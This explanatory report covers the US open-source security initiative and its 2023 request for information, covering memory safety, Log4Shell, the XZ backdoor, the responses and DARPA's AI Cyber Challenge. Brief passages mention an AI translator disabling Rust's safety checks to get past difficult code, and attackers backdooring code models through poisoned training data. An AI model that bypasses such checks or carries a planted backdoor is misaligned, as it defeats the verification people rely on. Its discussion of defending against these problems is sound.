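# The White House Open-Source Software Security Initiative and its 2023 Request for Information

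## Why did the White House ask the public about open-source software?

The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, set up the Open-Source Software Security Initiative (OS3I) under President Biden. OS3I is a federal interagency working group on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share under its licence. On August 10, 2023, ONCD and four other agencies published a request for information (RFI), a formal call for public comment. They wanted to know how the government should help secure open-source software and spread memory-safe programming languages, which prevent one common and dangerous kind of programming error. They received 107 responses and published a summary in August 2024.

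The agencies had a plain interest in the answers because few organisations anywhere use more open-source software than the federal government does, according to *We Want Your Input to Help Secure Open Source Software*, the post that launched the request. Eric Goldstein, then at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the post with Camille Stewart Gloster, then at ONCD. They also called open-source software the foundation of 96% of the world's software. On the same day, Kemba Walden, the acting National Cyber Director, told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that 95% of "our technology" relies on it, according to The Record's *White House, CISA call for help with security of open source software*. Neither figure came with an explanation of how it was calculated, so both are best read as "nearly everything".

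### How one component reaches thousands of products

Programmers who need to compress a file or open an encrypted connection seldom write the code themselves. They download a component that someone else wrote, usually from a package repository such as PyPI for Python. That component becomes a dependency, meaning that their program needs it to work. It generally has dependencies of its own, which the download tool also fetches without asking about each one. A hospital or federal agency that buys the finished product gets all of these components, including ones the seller never specifically chose.

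A flaw near the bottom of such a stack affects everything above it, and repairs spread much more slowly than the flaw did. The maintainer, who looks after the project and decides which changes enter it, can publish a corrected version in an afternoon. But every company that built on the old version must then adopt the new one and ship an update, and every customer must install it. Many customers will not know that they need to. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Securing the Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024), OS3I's report on its first full year of public work, notes that it is hard for end users to identify all the open-source code in the products they run. It also notes that good security practice is uneven because volunteers do much of the development, and that the companies that use the code contribute inconsistently to its upkeep.

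### Memory safety

The RFI put memory safety first. A running program stores each item of data in a section of the computer's memory called a buffer. In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer must make sure that the program stays inside the buffer. If the programmer forgets a check, the program can read or overwrite adjacent memory.

Heartbleed, a flaw that came to light in April 2014, shows how little it takes. It was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a large part of the web used for encrypted connections. OpenSSL supported a "heartbeat" message, with which one computer checks that another is still there:

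1. The first computer sends a short piece of text, together with a number giving the length of the text. The second computer is supposed to send the same text back.
2. An attacker sends a three-letter word but enters 40,000 as its length.
3. OpenSSL does not compare that number with the size of the message that arrived. It prepares a reply of 40,000 bytes and fills it by copying from memory, starting at the first letter of the word.
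4. The first three bytes of the reply are the word. The other 39,997 are whatever the server happened to have in memory just after it, which might include passwords or the private key that protects the server's encrypted traffic.

The attacker could not choose which piece of memory came back, but could send the request again. At the time, about 17% of secure web servers, or half a million machines, were estimated to be vulnerable. The fix was a check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length is longer than its actual contents.

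A memory-safe language supplies that check itself, so the programmer cannot leave it out by accident. The same mistake would produce an error or stop the program instead of exposing the server's secrets. Most languages in use are already memory-safe, as Microsoft (2019) explained, because they rely on garbage collection, which automatically tracks memory while the program runs. This often adds too much overhead for operating systems and networking software, which is why much low-level code is still written in C or C++. Rust is important in this debate because it is memory-safe without a garbage collector and makes many of its checks before the program runs.

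ONCD's January 2024 report attributed "70% or more" of vulnerabilities to memory-safety problems. That wording needs care because the sources cited in the report's notes cover only Microsoft's software and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Microsoft source is a 2019 talk by Matt Miller, which the company's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) also uses. Microsoft's figure is that memory-safety errors cause approximately 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes and enters in the public CVE catalogue. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives a similar figure of around 70%, based on 912 high or critical security bugs in the browser's stable version since 2015.

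So the figure describes flaws in one company's products and one browser, both of which contain a lot of C and C++, not flaws in all software or all open-source software. The words "or more" somewhat overstate the evidence. A joint government report from the Australian Cyber Security Centre quotes a more careful version from Consumer Reports: roughly 60 to 70% of vulnerabilities in browsers, operating-system kernels and C/C++ code. For such code the finding looks solid, since Microsoft and Chromium reached it separately. A White House (2024) press release also traced Heartbleed, the Morris worm of 1988 and the Slammer worm of 2003 to memory-safety flaws.

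### Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software library Log4j, pushed the government into action. Java programs use Log4j to record what they are doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit corporation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In July 2013 a member of the community proposed a feature that let Log4j look up data on other machines, and supplied the code for it. The Log4j team reviewed and accepted it. But Log4j also carried out these lookups when the instruction appeared in the text it was recording, much of which comes from strangers. An attacker could, for example, type a specially formed string into a login box, and Log4j would record it, contact a server of the attacker's choosing and run the code that came back. The flaw went unreported for eight years.

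The fullest account of the Log4j flaw is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). President Biden created the Board to examine major cyber incidents. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache's developers worked on the repair in public, as open-source projects do, and tagged a candidate version on December 6. On December 9, a Chinese security firm posted a screenshot of a working attack. The Board thought it was reasonable to guess, but could not verify, that the firm or someone connected with it had worked out the flaw from the candidate version. Apache moved its official release up to December 10. Government analysts gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

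Organisations had to search their own systems and question their suppliers to find Log4j, because nobody has a list of its users or of the products that contain it. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on this work. The Board's recommendations included better tools for software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of the components in software. The Board also found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and as of July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. But it warned that no authoritative source on exploitation exists, and it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

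XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, was sabotaged. Its lead maintainer was a volunteer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan took part in the project, while other accounts, probably fakes from the same campaign, pressured Collin. Jia Tan eventually gained maintainer's rights and in February 2024 used them to release a version with a backdoor, or hidden way in. Nobody has established who was behind the name.

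Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on a test system had slowed from 0.3 seconds to about 0.8. His public report of March 29, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows how well the attackers understood dependencies. They disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The line that activated it was only in the packaged release, so anyone reading the project's source repository would have missed it. Their target was OpenSSH, a separate program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it to work with a component called systemd, whose library depends on XZ's. Through that dependency, anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on an affected server. Freund found the backdoor early,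 when the bad versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

The XZ backdoor came to light more than seven months after the RFI, so it was not a reason for the request, but it did affect how the government interpreted the responses. The White House's *Summary of the 2023 Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2024) cites it alongside Log4Shell as a sign of the systemic damage that neglected security can do. In Atlantic Council's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), a CISA contributor distinguished vulnerabilities that lie dormant in a package from malicious takeovers of the package itself. Cybersecurity Dive reported that two CISA officials, Jack Cable and Aeva Black, said security should not rest on a lone maintainer and that companies using the code should support it with money or developers' time.

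Neither incident involved a memory-safety flaw. Log4j is written in Java, which is memory-safe, and it was working as designed. XZ Utils is written in C, but a rewrite in Rust would not have helped, since a trusted maintainer can put a backdoor into code in any language. It is odd, then, that a working group that arose from Log4Shell made memory-safe languages its first priority. The best defence of that choice is Cable's argument at Black Hat that a rewrite is expensive but permanently removes a whole class of flaws. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, agreed in part. He told The Record that new projects are the easy case, and that the real difficulty is getting the most exposed parts of existing software rewritten. Neither argument addresses the problem of overworked volunteers, and the agencies needed other ideas for that.

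### The working group

ONCD's *Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2023) says that ONCD and the office of the Federal Chief Information Officer in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) founded OS3I in 2021, "following the aftermath of the Log4Shell vulnerability". ONCD's January 2024 report and the August 2024 summary both give 2022. The documents don't settle the date, but 2022 seems more likely because Log4Shell became public on December 9, 2021, three weeks before the end of the year. Perhaps officials began to meet that December and made the initiative formal afterwards.

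By January 2024 OS3I had staff-level representatives from fourteen bodies. Besides ONCD, OMB and CISA they were:

- the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services;
- the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
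- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Digital Service in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the National Security Agency, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The group had a mandate from the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, in which the administration promised to invest in secure software, "including memory-safe languages". The strategy's implementation plan made this a numbered task. The Office of the National Cyber Director's launch statement, *Request for Information* (2023), gives the number as 4.1.2, but the RFI itself gives it as 4.2.1.

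### What the agencies asked

ONCD, CISA, NSF, DARPA and OMB issued the RFI jointly. Goldstein and Stewart Gloster compared the task to the Federal Aid Highway Act of 1956, which authorised $25 billion for 41,000 miles of road, and wondered what a public works programme for open-source software might look like. The comparison overstates the RFI, which had no funding. But they acknowledged that the first step was to find out what kinds of investment were needed, and Cable was also openly unsure whether the government should help rewrite popular components or focus on educating developers.

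The agencies set out five areas in which they might act:

| Area | What the agencies listed under it |
|---|---|
| Secure open-source software foundations | Memory-safe languages, including rewrites of critical components and tools to automate them; reducing entire classes of vulnerabilities; strengthening the software supply chain, for example by tracking dependencies and detecting malicious development; developer education |
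| Sustaining open-source communities and governance | Maintenance plans and governance structures for critical components |
| Behavioural and economic incentives | Ways of paying developers that reward secure practice; cybersecurity insurance; "appropriately-tailored" software liability |
| Research, development and innovation | Artificial intelligence and machine learning as aids to secure software development |
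| International collaboration | Shared priorities and dependencies; ways for governments to work with each other and with open-source communities |

The first area has four sub-areas, each with its own list of options, while the other areas are each described in a line or two. Respondents could add their own solutions under every heading.

The agencies asked which areas should come first, which were most urgent, what technical, policy or economic obstacles the government should expect, and which ideas would also apply to other fields. They requested specific policies with an estimated budget and timetable, and told respondents to keep to what they knew. They also invited "Gordian Knot" ideas, which are changes of perspective that might make an intractable problem easy.

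The process had three phases. In the first, people could send in questions about the RFI until August 18, 2023, and the government was to post selected answers by August 28. In the second, respondents could submit up to ten pages in eleven-point type, plus an optional appendix of up to five pages about themselves. The Linux Foundation's *What You Need to Know About the US Federal Government's RFI* lists the original deadline of October 9, which the agencies later moved to November 8. In the third, the government would review and publish the responses, and might invite some respondents to say more.

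An RFI has little legal force. The Federal Register published *Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2023) as a notice, and a notice of this sort creates no duties. Nobody had to answer, and the agencies promised that the choice would not affect anyone's chances of a later government contract or award. The agencies could use the answers to set their priorities, but nothing in the RFI obliged them to follow the advice they got. They could not use the RFI to pay a maintainer, or to make a company rewrite its code, since a binding federal regulation ordinarily starts with a proposed rule and a round of comments on that text. At Black Hat, Walden had asked the audience how the government might "influence, encourage, require" memory-safe languages, but requiring them would have needed a different legal instrument.

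## What did the 107 responses recommend, and where did they disagree?

The responses came from large technology companies, open-source foundations, security firms, universities and individuals. They mostly agreed that programmers should use memory-safe languages for new software and learn secure coding, that developers should hear about flaws sooner, and that governments should coordinate their rules. They disagreed about who should do the work, who should pay for it, and whether the government should require it.

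### How the agencies made the summary

Staff from the fourteen bodies in OS3I read the submissions and sorted them by the main area each addressed. In the White House summary's bar chart, most responses fall under "secure open-source software foundations". That is weak evidence of what respondents thought most important, because the agencies had described this area in by far the most detail and respondents could skip whatever they liked. Some respondents put other areas first, such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, which both thought incentives mattered most.

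Apart from the chart, the summary seldom gives numbers. It reports that "most" respondents endorsed voluntary adoption of memory-safe languages while "several" supported mandates, so readers can't tell how many supported mandates. Its endnotes cite only 18 of the 107 submissions.

*The US Government, Open Source Software and Analyzing 786 Pages of Responses* (Holat, 2023) supplies some of the missing figures. Serkan Holat searched the submissions for keywords and then read the matches by hand. Holat found that 37 responses supported government funding, 8 supported changes to government purchasing, and 7 supported tax credits. Eleven mentioned the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, and ten mentioned Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. These counts are rough, since a keyword search misses responses that put the idea in other words. Holat was also an interested party, having submitted a proposal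 for a national public fund. The White House summary quotes that submission's praise of the German model, attributing it to Dalewind Software and Consultancy.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's unenthusiastic review, *The Good, the Not So Good, and the Puzzling*, acknowledged that condensing so many comments into 20 pages was hard. It described the result as a consolidation of submissions plus a "laundry list" of government initiatives, without concrete policy recommendations.

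### Three submissions compared with the summary

Three organisations published their advice in enough detail to check which recommendations survived: the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body with more than 100 members; Trail of Bits, a security company; and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2023), a think tank. Trail of Bits' *How CISA can improve OSS security* is the company's own summary of its submission.

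| Submission | Kept in the summary | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Guidance on tax credits; preference in government contracts for companies that support open-source projects; best practices for package repositories | Faster adoption of corrected components, which OpenSSF listed first; a dedicated incident-response team for open-source software |
| Trail of Bits | SBOMs made during the build; CISA guidance on reducing whole classes of flaws | Criteria for choosing which code to rewrite; a warning that reports of trivial flaws make developers ignore the serious ones |
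| IST | A database of products with vulnerable dependencies; shared responsibility for security | A review of liability rules; cybersecurity insurance; similar measures for AI supply chains |

The White House summary also softened a request from OpenSSF. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the US government decides whether to tell developers about a flaw it has found or keep it secret. OpenSSF asked the government to "eliminate or at least modernize" the process, because users remain open to attack while the flaw is secret. If the government kept the process, OpenSSF wanted it to publish how many flaws it withholds and to have voting members who prefer fixing flaws to exploiting them. The summary reports this as one respondent noting the importance of "modernizing" the process.

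The summary also has no section on the answers to the agencies' question about which ideas would carry over to other fields. IST answered that AI vendors should provide security attestations, which are formal statements about how they develop their products, and that market incentives let AI developers treat security as an afterthought.

### Memory-safe languages: mandates and rewrites

The summary doesn't give reasons for mandates or identify their supporters, so the case for mandates has to come from other parts of the responses. Multiple respondents thought private companies were unlikely to translate old code without an incentive. In the extracts that Holat collected, Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, reported that some organisations regarded the government's talk of security as "pageantry" because it had not held software makers accountable. Sonatype didn't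 share that belief but urged the government to take clear, public steps. If many companies think this way, a voluntary programme will mainly attract those that already care about memory safety.

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made the fullest case against mandatory rewriting of software in memory-safe languages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Open Source Software Security Should Focus on Adoption of Memory Safe Programming* sets out the Coalition's argument that a mandate could do more harm than good, especially in the short term, because rewriting is expensive, risks new faults and may slow products down. The Coalition said that for some products, encryption or multifactor authentication might be a better use of the money. It also opposed any rule that names particular languages, since a regulation may last for decades and the best language may change in that time.

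Other respondents doubted that the choice of language matters as much as the agencies assumed. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, thought that an experienced, security-minded C++ programmer would probably write safer code than a novice in Rust. The OWASP Foundation, which works on web application security, listed thirteen kinds of weakness that memory safety does not address, including faulty authorisation and bad configuration. The Apache Software Foundation made a similar point in *The ASF Response to “Open Source Software Security”*, citing its experience with Log4Shell.

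These are good arguments against an order to rewrite everything, but OpenSSF and Trail of Bits supported rewriting without asking for such an order. The arguments are less persuasive against requiring new products to use some memory-safe language, and the Coalition itself preferred such languages for new projects.

For old code, the practical question was which parts to rewrite. Trail of Bits wanted the government to sponsor rewrites in Rust of components that are widely used, poorly covered by tests and prone to memory-safety flaws. While it was drafting its response, attackers were exploiting just such a flaw in libwebp, an image library. MITRE (2023), a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, borrowed a test from Kelly Shortridge, an engineer at the company Fastly. Under this test, code deserves priority if:

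1. it processes input from untrusted sources;
2. its language is not memory-safe;
3. it runs without a sandbox, meaning that nothing confines the damage if an attacker takes it over.

Shortridge's test identifies the code that an attacker can most easily reach and use, while Trail of Bits also considers how many people depend on it. Neither set of criteria includes whether the maintainers want a rewrite. MITRE's example was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which is written in C. In October 2023 its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, disclosed a memory-safety flaw and admitted that a memory-safe language would have made it impossible, but he still had no plans to port curl. He was willing to use more dependencies written in safe languages and perhaps to replace parts of curl piece by piece. He said this was happening at "near glacial speed" and that anyone unhappy about that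 was welcome to help.

The Apache Software Foundation said more generally that memory safety "must be a goal, not an absolute requirement". It advised against copying a large program feature by feature, because rewritten code needs an active community with the capacity to maintain it. Such a copy needs developers who know both the old and the new code, which stretches the existing team, and must reproduce old behaviour that might be better dropped. Apache preferred new, independent projects that do the same job, with tests of whether they follow the same communication protocols. Such projects can attract newcomers as well as willing members of the old project.

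Later experience suggests that getting people to use the new code is at least as hard as writing it. David Nalley, director of developer experience at Amazon Web Services, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that many of the packages Amazon had tried to rewrite did not gain significant adoption. His team helped rewrite sudo, the program that lets a Linux user run a command with an administrator's powers, and encouraged Linux distributions to include the new version. The distributions objected that it had too many dependencies, and the team had to redo it. Nalley gave no figures, but his account is credible because he was describing his own company's disappointments. The sudo case also shows that a rewrite can add a new risk while removing an old one, since every extra dependency is more outside code to trust.

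In 2023, OpenSSF put adoption first and memory safety last on its list of eight priorities. It noted that eighteen months after Log4Shell, 30% of Log4j downloads from Maven Central, the main repository for Java, were still vulnerable versions. By 2025 the share was 13%, according to OpenSSF's chief security architect, Christopher Robinson, even though a free corrected version had been available for nearly four years. If developers are this slow to install a repaired version of the same program, they will probably be slower to switch to a different one. The agencies' summary would have been better with more on adoption.

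### Who should pay

Open-source licences let companies use code without paying for it, so each company can leave the upkeep to others. In a 2023 survey by Tidelift, 60% of maintainers called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and 13% earned most or all of their income from the work. The survey also found that 58% had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift's business is paying maintainers, but Apache also described open-source software as largely the work of volunteers.

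Supporters of direct public funding mostly pointed to the Sovereign Tech Fund, through which Germany pays to maintain important open-source components. GitHub, the code-hosting company, suggested expanding the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that already received US government money. The Eclipse Foundation proposed a three-year pilot. A public fund can cover dull but necessary expenses that no single company has much reason to pay. For example, the Rust Foundation was spending more than $40,000 a month to host the Rust package repository. It said that a handful of companies covered such costs for several of the most popular languages, and that losing one donor could effectively bankrupt a foundation.

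The sharpest objection concerned who would run such a fund. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helps projects get security reviews, told the agencies that "very few good feelings" existed towards government involvement after decades of secrecy and spying. It said nobody in open source would willingly join projects that agencies ran directly. This is an argument for routing public money through an independent intermediary, as the Cybersecurity Coalition recommended. The Rust Foundation added that the money would have to cross borders with little bureaucracy, because maintainers live all over the world.

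Tax credits would require less new administration. OpenSSF pointed out that the United States already has a research and development credit, but many small organisations don't know about it or can't work out how to claim it. It asked the tax authorities to explain how the credit applies to open-source security. The credit might persuade a company to lend some engineers to open-source projects, but it would do little for an unpaid maintainer who doesn't have a business through which to claim it.

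OpenSSF also wanted the government to favour contractors that contribute money or engineers to the open-source projects in their products. It presented this as a way to raise investment without tax dollars, though contractors could recover the cost through higher prices. MITRE thought it would be difficult to reward companies that do a real share of the work without also rewarding token contributions.

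Respondents also differed on what companies should give. The Apache Software Foundation thought engineers' time "vastly preferred" to money, because engineers learn how the project works and bring first-hand knowledge of what users need. Tidelift wanted maintainers paid directly and had some evidence from a trial. From June 2022 it paid a group of maintainers to adopt security practices that OpenSSF recommends, and their projects' scores rose and surpassed those of comparable packages. But Tidelift was testing its own product, and maintainers who accept such an offer may already care more about security. The two approaches suit different projects, since a large foundation can take on engineers from companies, while a lone maintainer may mainly need to be paid for their time.

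Voluntary contributions have a mixed record. After Log4Shell, technology companies pledged more than $30 million in services, infrastructure and staff. Aeva Black, who led CISA's open-source security programme for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the contributions had "not materialized at the amount promised". Nalley said that Amazon was investing more than it had just after Log4Shell. These accounts support a standing fund or a purchasing rule, since companies can withdraw pledges whenever their priorities change.

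The Apache Software Foundation warned against funding only the search for flaws. Funders like audits and automated scanners, which list possible problems, but they often leave repairs out of the budget. Scanners also raise many false alarms, and someone who understands the project must examine each one. Apache asked funders to have their own developers check the results before passing them on, or to pay the project to do it. The White House summary included Apache's main point, that funding must cover repairs as well as discovery. That need has become more pressing since AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers.

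### Liability and the pull of European law

The National Cybersecurity Strategy had raised the prospect of making software companies liable for insecure products, with safe harbours to protect anyone who met certain conditions. IST argued that existing market incentives let developers treat security as an afterthought, which is the basic case for liability. It wanted the government to review who is responsible for managing flaws and to consider insurance and "appropriately-tailored" liability.

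Respondents used "safe harbour" for quite different kinds of protection:

- Some wanted one for open-source maintainers and contributors, especially volunteers, who publish code without being paid for it.
- OpenSSF proposed one for companies that support the open-source projects they use. It noted that Congress had created similar shields before, including one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.
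- The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted one for existing code in languages that are not memory-safe.

The protection for volunteers is the easiest to justify. MITRE reasoned from the economic idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. End users have little control over the code. Volunteers are scattered, change often and lack the money to check everything. That leaves the company that chooses the component, builds it into a product and earns money from the result. The other two proposals are more open to abuse. A shield for contributors could let a company buy immunity with a modest donation. A shield for old code would protect the software that most needs attention, unless it came with an expiry date.

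The European Union's draft Cyber Resilience Act made the issue urgent. MITRE warned that the draft could make maintainers liable for flaws in products that other people sell, depending on how the law defined "commercial" activity, which might include a volunteer accepting small donations. Maintainers might then stop publishing or try to bar Europeans from using their code, so MITRE urged the US government to lobby for a change. The Apache Software Foundation welcomed the act's general aims but wanted its duties to apply when somebody deploys software for commercial gain, rather than when somebody creates it. Tidelift called unfunded mandates of this sort an "actively bad" idea, citing a prominent maintainer who deleted widely used projects when asked to turn on two-factor authentication.

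Almost none of this appeared in the White House's summary, although several prominent respondents thought the draft dangerous. The White House instead reported that respondents saw value in coordinating with Europe and learning from its experience with the act. Some did, including RTX, the aerospace and defence company, which wanted the US and Europe to share common definitions. The objections may have mattered less by August 2024, because they concerned a draft. Cybersecurity Dive later described the European legislation as holding businesses responsible for the open-source code they use, which is closer to what Apache and MITRE wanted.

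Similar disputes arise under American rules. Federal agencies must collect security attestations from the producers of the software they use, and some have sent the form to the Python Software Foundation. The foundation has a standard letter of refusal, *SSDF Request Response*, in which it explains that it supplies no software directly to any federal agency and only supports free software that people distribute online. MITRE wanted to protect maintainers from liability but also called for tools to gather attestations from them. These goals could conflict, because a lawyer might later use a signed statement about security practices against the person who signed it.

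### SBOMs from the build or from finished software

Respondents broadly supported software bills of materials, which are lists of a program's components, and one company, Manifest Cyber, called standardising them a "bedrock requirement". They disagreed about when to make the lists. During a build, tools fetch the software's dependencies, translate the source code into a form that computers can run, and package the result. A tool that runs during the build can record each component and its exact version. A tool that examines the finished product must recognise components from the traces they leave, and the build may have removed their names or merged their code.

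The White House summary says that many SBOMs are made by scanning finished software, but that build-time tools are preferable because they have better information. Its only citation for this is the submission from Trail of Bits, which also wanted the government to fund the necessary tools. Trail of Bits is surely right about accuracy, but scanning finished software has practical advantages that the summary omits. A hospital, for example, can scan a product without the seller's help, use the result to check the seller's own list, and include old products that nobody will build again.

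Build-time lists also require work from whoever runs the build, and Tidelift expected volunteers to ignore such paperwork. Someone else can do this work by repeating the build. Google has since developed OSS Rebuild, which does this for open-source packages and adds the build information to existing SBOMs, without changing the package repositories. It is probably best to ask commercial sellers for build-time lists and to use scans as a check and a fallback.

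Even a complete SBOM does not show whether a product uses the faulty part of a vulnerable component, so respondents also wanted statements, known as VEX, that tell customers whether a flaw actually affects a product. The Apache Software Foundation warned that without them, maintainers and operators face "security alert fatigue". An SBOM would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, since it would have listed XZ Utils as an ordinary component, but it would have helped administrators find the affected machines afterwards. One respondent in Holat's collection asked whether any part of the federal government had a machine-readable list of its own software, and thought that "all indications" pointed to no.

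### AI translation of old code

Several respondents hoped that machines would be able to translate C into Rust reliably, which would remove much of the argument over the cost of rewriting, but they acknowledged that full automation needed more research. According to the White House, respondents thought large language models might do the translation but would need significant human oversight at first and less over time. They also wanted agreed validation methods before anyone relied on AI to write secure code, create tests, choose reviewers or repair flaws.

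Checking the translated code is hard. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, but only where the language's safety checks are on, and a translator can turn them off to get past a difficult passage. The compiler also doesn't check whether the new program does the same job as the old one. Somebody has to run both on the same inputs and compare the results, or prove mathematically that they match. Trail of Bits' first candidates for rewriting were components with poor test coverage, so there are few existing tests to run on both versions. If the model that translates the code also writes the tests, the tests may contain the same mistakes about what the old code does.

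OpenSSF was more worried about AI-written code in general, which in 2023 it judged likely to be insecure. It asked for research on making secure output the default and on stopping attackers from planting backdoors in code by tampering with models' training data. Models have improved greatly since then, so the respondents' view of how well a machine can translate code is out of date, but their demand for validation still holds, whether a person or a machine writes the code. Maintainers would also have to understand the translated program well enough to repair it, which could require a longtime C programmer to learn a new language as well as a new codebase.

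## What did the agencies promise, and what came of it?

The August 2024 summary ended with a list of twelve activities that members of OS3I had finished or planned. DARPA's have produced the most results. It ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, and it is now testing tools that translate C into Rust. Activities that relied on civilian officials' time and contacts have fared worse since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and OS3I appears to have stopped.

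The White House presented the list as a reply to the RFI, writing that the government "has heard the community and is mobilizing on these recommendations". But the list consists mostly of work that was older than the responses and matched what respondents wanted. The AI competition began in 2023. Talks with the European Union about open-source software began in December 2022, eight months before the RFI, and the idea for the translation programme dates from the same month.

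| Activity | Agencies | In August 2024 | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | NSF, DHS, CISA, DARPA | AI competition under way; the other main projects new | Competition finished in August 2025; C-to-Rust tools in testing in September 2026; a former official says DHS's funding promise lapsed |
| Security of package repositories | CISA | Done | Voluntary principles in use since February 2024 |
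| Work with open-source communities | CISA | Under way | Leading specialists gone by June 2026 |
| SBOMs | CISA, DARPA | Under way; one DARPA project new | CISA issued a draft update of its minimum contents for SBOMs in August 2025 |
| Supply-chain tools | DHS, CISA | First tool done | OpenSSF took over Protobom, which converts SBOMs between two formats, in 2024 |
| First federal open-source program office, a team that manages an agency's use of open-source software | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services | Done | Open in August 2024 |
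| Severity ratings for flaws | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Under way | Under way in August 2024 |
| Education and training | ONCD, Department of Labor | Under way | Nearly $200 million in apprenticeship grants, not only for software, by August 2024 |
| International collaboration | DHS, CISA | Under way | Momentum with Europe lost under Trump, according to a former official |
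| Replacing parts of old software | DARPA | Under way | Research under way in August 2024 |
| Public-private partnerships | CISA | Under way | More than 160 commitments to a secure-design pledge by August 2024; leading staff have since left |
| Formal methods, which prove mathematically that code behaves as intended | ONCD, DARPA | ONCD report done; DARPA research under way | Research under way in August 2024 |

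Entries that stop in 2024 rest on the summary alone, and the work may have continued.

### The $11 million and the security grants

The main new promise outside DARPA was the Open-Source Software Prevalence Initiative, which was meant to find out where critical infrastructure uses open-source components. Nobody had been able to determine this during the search for Log4j. Harry Coker, then National Cyber Director, launched the initiative in a speech at the DEF CON hacker conference on August 10, 2024 (White House, 2024). Coker said it would work with the national laboratories and look at operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

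Coker said that DHS was investing over $11 million in open-source security under the 2021 infrastructure law, and that the initiative would "take advantage of that investment". By that wording, the money could also have covered other work. But The Record's *Biden administration pledges $11 million to open source security initiative* treated the whole sum as the initiative's budget. ONCD gave the reporter few details.

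Aeva Black, formerly of CISA, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that "those promises are not being followed through". Black was well placed to know what CISA had planned but had left by then, and the remark doesn't show how much DHS had spent or which work it had dropped. Spending records or a published survey of infrastructure would be better evidence.

NSF opened the grant track it had promised, with awards of up to $1.5 million for improving the safety, security and privacy of open-source projects. The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, applied for that amount in January 2025. PyPI mostly relied on people to report malicious packages after they were uploaded, and the foundation wanted to build tools to check every new package on upload. NSF recommended the proposal for funding, but the grant terms required the foundation to affirm that it would run no programmes promoting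 diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law.

The foundation withdrew in October 2025 over this condition, which was unrelated to security. It said the condition would cover all its activities, not just the security project, and that the government could demand back money the foundation had already spent. Withdrawing was costly for an organisation with an annual budget of about $5 million. The White House summary had cited the foundation as one of two respondents that wanted public money for the non-profits behind package repositories, and the government came close to granting that request.

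### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom competed or helped run the contest, give the fullest account in *SoK*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where each could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language models.

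The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers drew 48 scored challenges from 24 real projects written in C or Java, including curl, Log4j and XZ Utils. They planted 63 flaws, most of them new imitations of old ones, so that a model couldn't simply recall the answer from its training data. Systems could score in four ways:

- one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program;
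- three to six for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working;
- up to one for judging correctly whether a scanner's warning was real;
- up to seven for a report that correctly linked the findings about one flaw, with a loss of up to seven for wrong links.

The organisers based these weights on how much of a developer's time each result would save or waste. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's total. Repairs were worth three times as much as discoveries, which fits the Apache Software Foundation's complaint that funders pay people to find flaws but neglect fixing them.

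Most teams used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. They also had a language model read the code, pick out suspicious passages and write inputs to trigger possible flaws. To repair a flaw, a model proposed a change, and the system rebuilt the program and checked that the input no longer triggered the flaw. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests.

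DARPA announced that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The last-placed team scored 9.6.

These gaps don't reliably measure the quality of each team's methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of them to whether a system kept running. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stalled partway through, probably because a challenge based on the network tool Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Even after stalling, Theori would have come second if it had been more careful about the repairs it submitted, only 31.7% of which were correct.

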